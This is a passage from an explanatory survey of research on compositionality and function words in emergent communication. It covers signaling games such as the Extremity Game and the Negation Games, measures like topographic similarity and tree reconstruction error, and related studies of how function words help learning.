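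LaCroix concludes that the code is compositional for the senders but not for the receiver. The senders still use "dress" for the same two outfits, whatever happens to "red". Because the argument is about a code that has already formed, LaCroix thinks a different learning rule alone won't help and that modelers need a different game architecture.

Freeborn accepts this diagnosis but keeps the game and changes what the receiver can learn. The "minimalist" receiver has an urn for each signal instead of each pair of signals. After a success with "red" and "dress", it adds a ball for the red dress to both urns. If the receiver simply pooled the two urns and drew a ball, it would choose the red dress only half the time, because the "red" urn fills up with equal numbers of balls for the red dress and the red suit, and the "dress" urn with equal numbers for the red dress and the blue dress. Freeborn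 therefore adds a softmax, which makes the receiver strongly favor the act with the most support. In the simulation, the sender and receiver then learn the code, and replacing a signal loses almost exactly half a bit of information.

Freeborn's "generalist" receiver keeps counts for single signals, for pairs and for their combinations with acts. Whether it passes the test depends on how it treats a new signal. If it starts every combination that includes "rouge" from the same low count, it loses almost a whole bit, as Barrett's receiver does. If it assumes that "rouge" is independent of everything it has learned about "dress", it loses about half a bit. So besides storing information about the parts, the receiver needs a rule for using that information when another part is unfamiliar, and Freeborn supplies that rule.

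Freeborn counts Steinert-Threlkeld's model among those that escape LaCroix's problem because its agents are neural networks, which can learn from the separate components of their input. But this argument is about what such networks can do, and nobody appears to have run the replacement test on the agents from the Extremity Game.

The design of the Attentional Receiver determines part of the result before training. If the sender replaced "least" with a new signal, the first stage would still pick size after receiving "size", because it never receives the M_P signal. The second stage would have four sizes and an unfamiliar signal. If it chose at random between the smallest and the largest, it would be right half the time, compared with a quarter for a receiver that had learned only whole messages. But training did not prepare the second stage for a missing polarity, so it might choose a middle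 size instead.

Even a good result on the replacement test would leave open whether the agents learned function words, because Freeborn's minimalist receiver passes that test with "red" and "dress", two content words that combine by intersection.

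## The author's related models and later tests

Two years before the Extremity Game, Steinert-Threlkeld built a signaling game around the function word "not" in *Compositional Signaling in a Complex World* (2016). The paper asks why languages are compositional and argues that, in a world with many states, simple agents learn to communicate more easily if they can combine signals. It became a chapter of Steinert-Threlkeld's Stanford dissertation, *Communication and Computation* (2017), which treats compositionality as an ability people use when they produce and interpret language, not only as a property of a system of symbols.

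### Learning to use negation

The Negation Game has 2n states, and a function f maps each state to its opposite, as danger is the opposite of safety. The agents have n ordinary signals and one negation signal. They learn with urns, as in the basic Lewis game, and a round works like this:

1. Nature picks a state, and the sender draws a signal from the urn for that state.
2. If the signal is an ordinary one, the sender sends it alone.
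3. If it is the negation signal, the sender draws an ordinary signal from the urn for the *opposite* state and sends the two together.
4. The receiver draws an act from the urn for the ordinary signal. If the message includes negation, the receiver performs the opposite act instead.

Suppose signal 1 has come to mean danger. To report safety, the sender can draw the negation signal, turn to the urn for danger and send "not 1". The receiver draws the act for danger but performs the act for safety instead.

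Without negation, the agents have only n ordinary signals for 2n states, so they can succeed at most half the time. Todd, Steinert-Threlkeld and Potts (2020), in *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents*, give the 2016 success rates after 10,000 rounds as between 0.605 and 0.851 for n between 2 and 8, all above the limit of 0.5.

The agents know from the start which states are opposites, which signal is negation and what it does. They have to learn only the ordinary signals and when to negate. The program also makes the receiver use the parts of a message, unlike the receivers in the models that LaCroix and Freeborn criticize. The receiver uses the same urn for signal 1 with or without negation, so practice with "1" also helps with "not 1".

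In a variant, the Functional Negation Game, the agents still know which signal is special but must choose its function from a short list. According to *Compositional Signaling in a Complex World*, this "presents no difficulty" once they know what the ordinary signals mean.

The negation games fall outside the theorem about trivial composition only because their messages vary in length. Sbardolini notes that some languages, such as Vietnamese and Coptic, explicitly mark both assertion and denial. If the agents had an assertion signal and had to use it whenever they didn't negate, every message would have two signals and the theorem would apply. Signal 1 would then mean "danger or safety", the negation signal would cover half of the states, and "not 1" would be the intersection of the two. "Size" and "least" in the Extremity Game can be read the same way. Without an assertion signal, "1" alone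 has to mean danger, and intersecting danger with another set of states can't produce safety.

Sbardolini (2022), in *On the Origin of Negation*, objects that the game assumes a relation between states that already has some of the logic of negation, and assumes that agents are aware of this relation. On Sbardolini's view, ordinary facts don't supply such a relation. For example, the keys can be both in the kitchen and on the counter, whereas "A" always rules out "not A". Sbardolini traces this incompatibility to the listener's choice between accepting and rejecting what a speaker says, since nobody can do both. Negation then begins as a marker used to form "not A", which a listener should accept when "A" should be rejected.

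Sbardolini keeps the learning mechanism of the 2016 game but lets the function f pair states that share a topic, such as water on the hill and water behind the mountain. This works because f only has to be one-to-one and map no state to itself. The agents would learn just as well if f paired danger with rain. They learn to use a signal for a relation they already have, and that relation is negation only because the modeler describes it that way.

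### Agreeing on which symbol negates

Todd and colleagues let the agents work out which symbol is negation. Their Learned Negation Game has n + 1 symbols, none of which has a special role at the start. Each agent records how well each symbol has worked as negation and uses that record to choose a negation symbol for each round. When a receiver gets two symbols and one is its chosen negation symbol, it negates the other, whatever their order. If neither is its chosen symbol, it picks one of the two at random and acts on that alone.

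In their Combined Negation Game, the agents also have to choose whether to ignore the negation symbol, treat it as an ordinary symbol, or treat it as negation.

| Game | What the agents start with | What they have to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Negation Game | the opposites, which signal negates, what it does | the ordinary signals, when to negate |
| Functional Negation Game | the opposites, which signal is special, a list of functions | what the signal does, when to use it |
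| Learned Negation Game | the opposites, the operation of negating | the ordinary symbols, when to negate, which symbol negates |
| Combined Negation Game | the opposites, a list of three functions | the ordinary symbols, when to negate, which symbol negates, what it does |

Todd and colleagues tested groups of two and five agents, each of which played both roles with every member of the group, including itself. In some groups the agents learned with urns, and in others they were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the peak success rate, averaged over ten runs.

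| Game and learner | 8 states, 2 agents | 8 states, 5 agents | 16 states, 2 agents | 16 states, 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, urns | 0.931 | 0.935 | 0.877 | 0.835 |
| Learned, networks | 0.849 | 0.872 | 0.756 | 0.762 |
| Combined, urns | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.777 | 0.671 |
| Combined, networks | 0.809 | 0.638 | 0.670 | 0.567 |

All the averages are above 0.5, the most that agents can achieve without negation. The result is weakest for five networks in the Combined game with 16 states, where the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.494 to 0.640, although the best run reached 0.838. A larger group made little difference when the agents already knew what the negation symbol did. When they had to agree on that too, going from two agents to five lowered the average by between 10 and 17 percentage points.

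These rates are peaks, which Todd and colleagues chose to show what the agents are capable of. Each is the best of about a hundred measurements in a run, so it overstates typical performance. The rates are also higher than the 2016 rates partly because the agents played far more rounds, and because the program regularly shrank the urn learners' accumulated rewards so that new experience still had an effect.

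Even in the Combined game, the agents are given negation as one of three options. They only have to learn that it scores higher than the other two, not invent it. The other two don't let a sender combine symbols, so agents using them can't score above 0.5.

In the negation games, the agents can learn which symbol expresses negation but not how to negate. In the Extremity Game, by contrast, the Attentional Receiver has to learn how to find the lowest or highest value, but the symbol's place is fixed.

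### The Extremity Game without slots

Lan and colleagues removed the fixed places from the message. In their version of the Extremity Game, a message is a pair of real numbers, or a point on a plane, with no role assigned to either number. The objects have five dimensions, so a strict context contains ten objects. The receiver produces five numbers, and its answer is correct if they are closer to the target than to any other object in the context.

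Continuous messages also make REINFORCE unnecessary. The program could compute how a small change to any weight in either network would affect the distance between the receiver's answer and the target. It could therefore train the two networks together by backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network to reduce its error.

When both agents had the same ten objects in a different order, they succeeded 63.78 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. When the receiver had a completely different set of objects, they still succeeded 60.22 percent of the time. In that condition, the sender has to convey the target's role rather than its size or shade, because the receiver's target is a different object.

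The agents did much worse in the non-strict contexts, where success fell to 33.06 percent with ten shared objects. Lan and colleagues report only overall success for these contexts, so it is unclear how the agents handled objects with two roles, which could distinguish modification from intersection.

Although any point on the plane was a possible message, the trained sender's messages formed distinct clusters, and in almost every condition each cluster corresponded closely to one role. The agents had in effect invented separate words, since the receiver was insensitive to variation within a cluster. When Lan and colleagues averaged ten messages from the same cluster and sent the result, the receiver did almost as well as with real messages, scoring 63.39 percent in strict shared contexts.

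The next question was whether those words had parts. Lan and colleagues adapted a well-known test on word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give "queen". If the messages for "most" and "least" differ in the same way on every dimension, then:

"largest" = "darkest" − "lightest" + "smallest"

For example, if "darkest" is the point (3, 4), "lightest" is (3, 1) and "smallest" is (0, 1), then "largest" should be near (0, 4). Lan and colleagues sent the predicted point to the receiver. In strict shared contexts, the receiver chose correctly 7.82 percent of the time, which is around chance.

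Addition may be the wrong rule, so they also trained a network to predict the fourth message from the other three. They left one dimension out of training and tested the network on it. The receiver succeeded 13.70 percent of the time with the predicted messages, again close to chance.

The plane could have held a code that satisfied the equation exactly, with ten clusters in a grid that had a column for each of the five dimensions and a row for each of the two polarities. The agents settled on an arrangement without this regularity, so each role seems to have had its own unanalyzed word.

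The function words of 2018 did not reappear in the later experiment, which had no slots, but other changes make it unclear whether removing the slots was the cause. The form of the messages, the training method and the number of dimensions also changed, and the receiver now had to construct an object instead of choosing one. It also had no attentional stage, so its closest counterpart from 2018 is the Basic Receiver, which didn't lead to function words even with slots. The experiment does show that the Extremity Game alone doesn't make agents build messages out of words like "most" and "least", even though the game is well suited to them.

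### Measuring non-trivial composition

The analogy test checks for one kind of structure. Korbak and colleagues asked whether commonly used measures would detect non-trivial composition if it emerged. They wrote nine codes for colored shapes by hand and scored them on seven measures. One code was trivially compositional, six were non-trivially compositional by their definition, and two were non-compositional controls.

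One of the non-trivial codes uses negation. It has a word x for boxes but no separate word for circles, which are "!x", or "not box". In another, message length depends on context, so a blue square gets one symbol if only its color matters and two if its shape matters as well. In an "entangled" code, colors and shapes are numbers, and the two symbols stand for their difference and their sum, modulo 10. Color 3 with shape 1 gives the message (2, 4), and color 4 with shape 1 gives (3, 5), so the messages share no symbols even though the objects have the same shape.

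This defeats topographic similarity, a popular measure of whether similar objects get similar messages. It and four other measures recognized only the simplest non-trivial codes, such as negation. The sixth measure was how well a network trained on some messages could interpret new ones, and it too was low for most of the non-trivial codes. Only tree reconstruction error recognized all six. It works as follows:

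1. Take the known structure of each meaning, such as (blue, circle).
2. Give each basic concept a vector, which is a list of numbers.
3. Combine the vectors for "blue" and "circle" by some rule to predict the message.
4. Adjust the vectors, and any adjustable parts of the rule, until the predictions fit the real messages as well as possible. The remaining mismatch is the error, and a low error means that the code is compositional.

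The result depends on the rule in step 3. Korbak and colleagues mainly used a linear rule, Au + Bv, where u and v are the two vectors and A and B are matrices that the program also adjusts. Simple addition gave similar scores. With a small neural network as the rule, the error was low even for the random code, because such a flexible rule can fit almost anything. This rule also failed to detect the context-sensitive code. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that any language could count as compositional if the rule had no limits.

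Even with a suitable rule, tree reconstruction error can't identify function words, since trivial and non-trivial codes both score well. Topographic similarity has a similar problem with the codes from 2018. We can measure it by comparing every two roles on how many concepts they differ on (dimension, polarity or both) and how many signals differ in their messages. The two counts always match for the Attentional pairs' code, so the correlation is 1. For the example of a Basic pair's code, it is −0.5. The measure separates these two codes, but a trivial code for "blue circle" would also score 1.

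### Attention and learnability in later work

*Emergent Communication with Attention* also found that attention affects the code, in a different setting. Its agents use two symbols from a vocabulary of 20 to communicate about images of two items of clothing, such as a T-shirt and a sneaker. The attention is soft, and both symbols go through the same mechanism, so the design doesn't give the two positions different roles. The agents with attention still learned to connect symbols with single items. They also did better at the game than agents without attention, whereas attention slightly lowered success in the Extremity Game.

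Better learning alone doesn't explain the effect, because agents with attention had more compositional codes than agents without it, even when both did about equally well in training. The benefit was reliable only when both the speaker and the listener had attention. For one of the two network types, giving attention to just one of them did not increase topographic similarity. The messages still combine only two independent meanings, such as "T-shirt" and "sneaker".

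Non-trivial composition has remained a minor topic in this field. In *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) review about ten years of research and recommend topographic similarity and generalization to new meanings as the standard measures. Korbak and colleagues had already found that both measures miss most non-trivial codes. Bailey and colleagues call Korbak's definition of compositionality unconventional, partly because it can include languages whose symbols have no meaning of their own. The changes they want to topographic similarity would extend it to synonyms and free word order. If researchers follow this advice, they could mistake a code with real function words for a failure.

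Other recent work starts from human languages to study what function words are useful for. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) examined text from 186 languages and found that function words are few but very frequent, occur in predictable grammatical contexts, and tend to stand at the edges of phrases.

To find out whether these properties help learners, they trained small language models from scratch on altered versions of English Wikipedia. They then tested the models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, leaving out pairs where a function word determined which sentence was grammatical.

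| Version of English | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 72.7 |
| Only five function words, one per grammatical category | 70.9 |
| Ten invented words in place of each function word | 69.7 |
| Function words moved away from the edges of phrases | 69.7 |
| Each function word determined by the word after it | 67.4 |
| Function words shuffled at random | 67.0 |
| No function words | 60.7 |

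The models learned best from unaltered English, though its advantage over the version with five function words was not statistically significant. Disrupting the link between function words and grammatical structure harmed learning more than changing their frequency or position did. Yang and colleagues suggest that function words help a learner identify where phrases begin and end and what kind of phrase each is. Languages that are easier to learn are more likely to survive from one generation to the next, which could explain why the three properties are widespread.

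This explanation couldn't apply in the Extremity Game. Its messages have only two signals, so there are no phrase boundaries to find, and the game has no new learners who must pick up a code that others already use. Yang and colleagues also studied a different set of words, leaving out grammatical endings, which would include "-est", and degree quantifiers, which would seem to include "most" and "least", because such words often behave partly like content words. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) studies grammatical endings in codes that neural networks develop among themselves.
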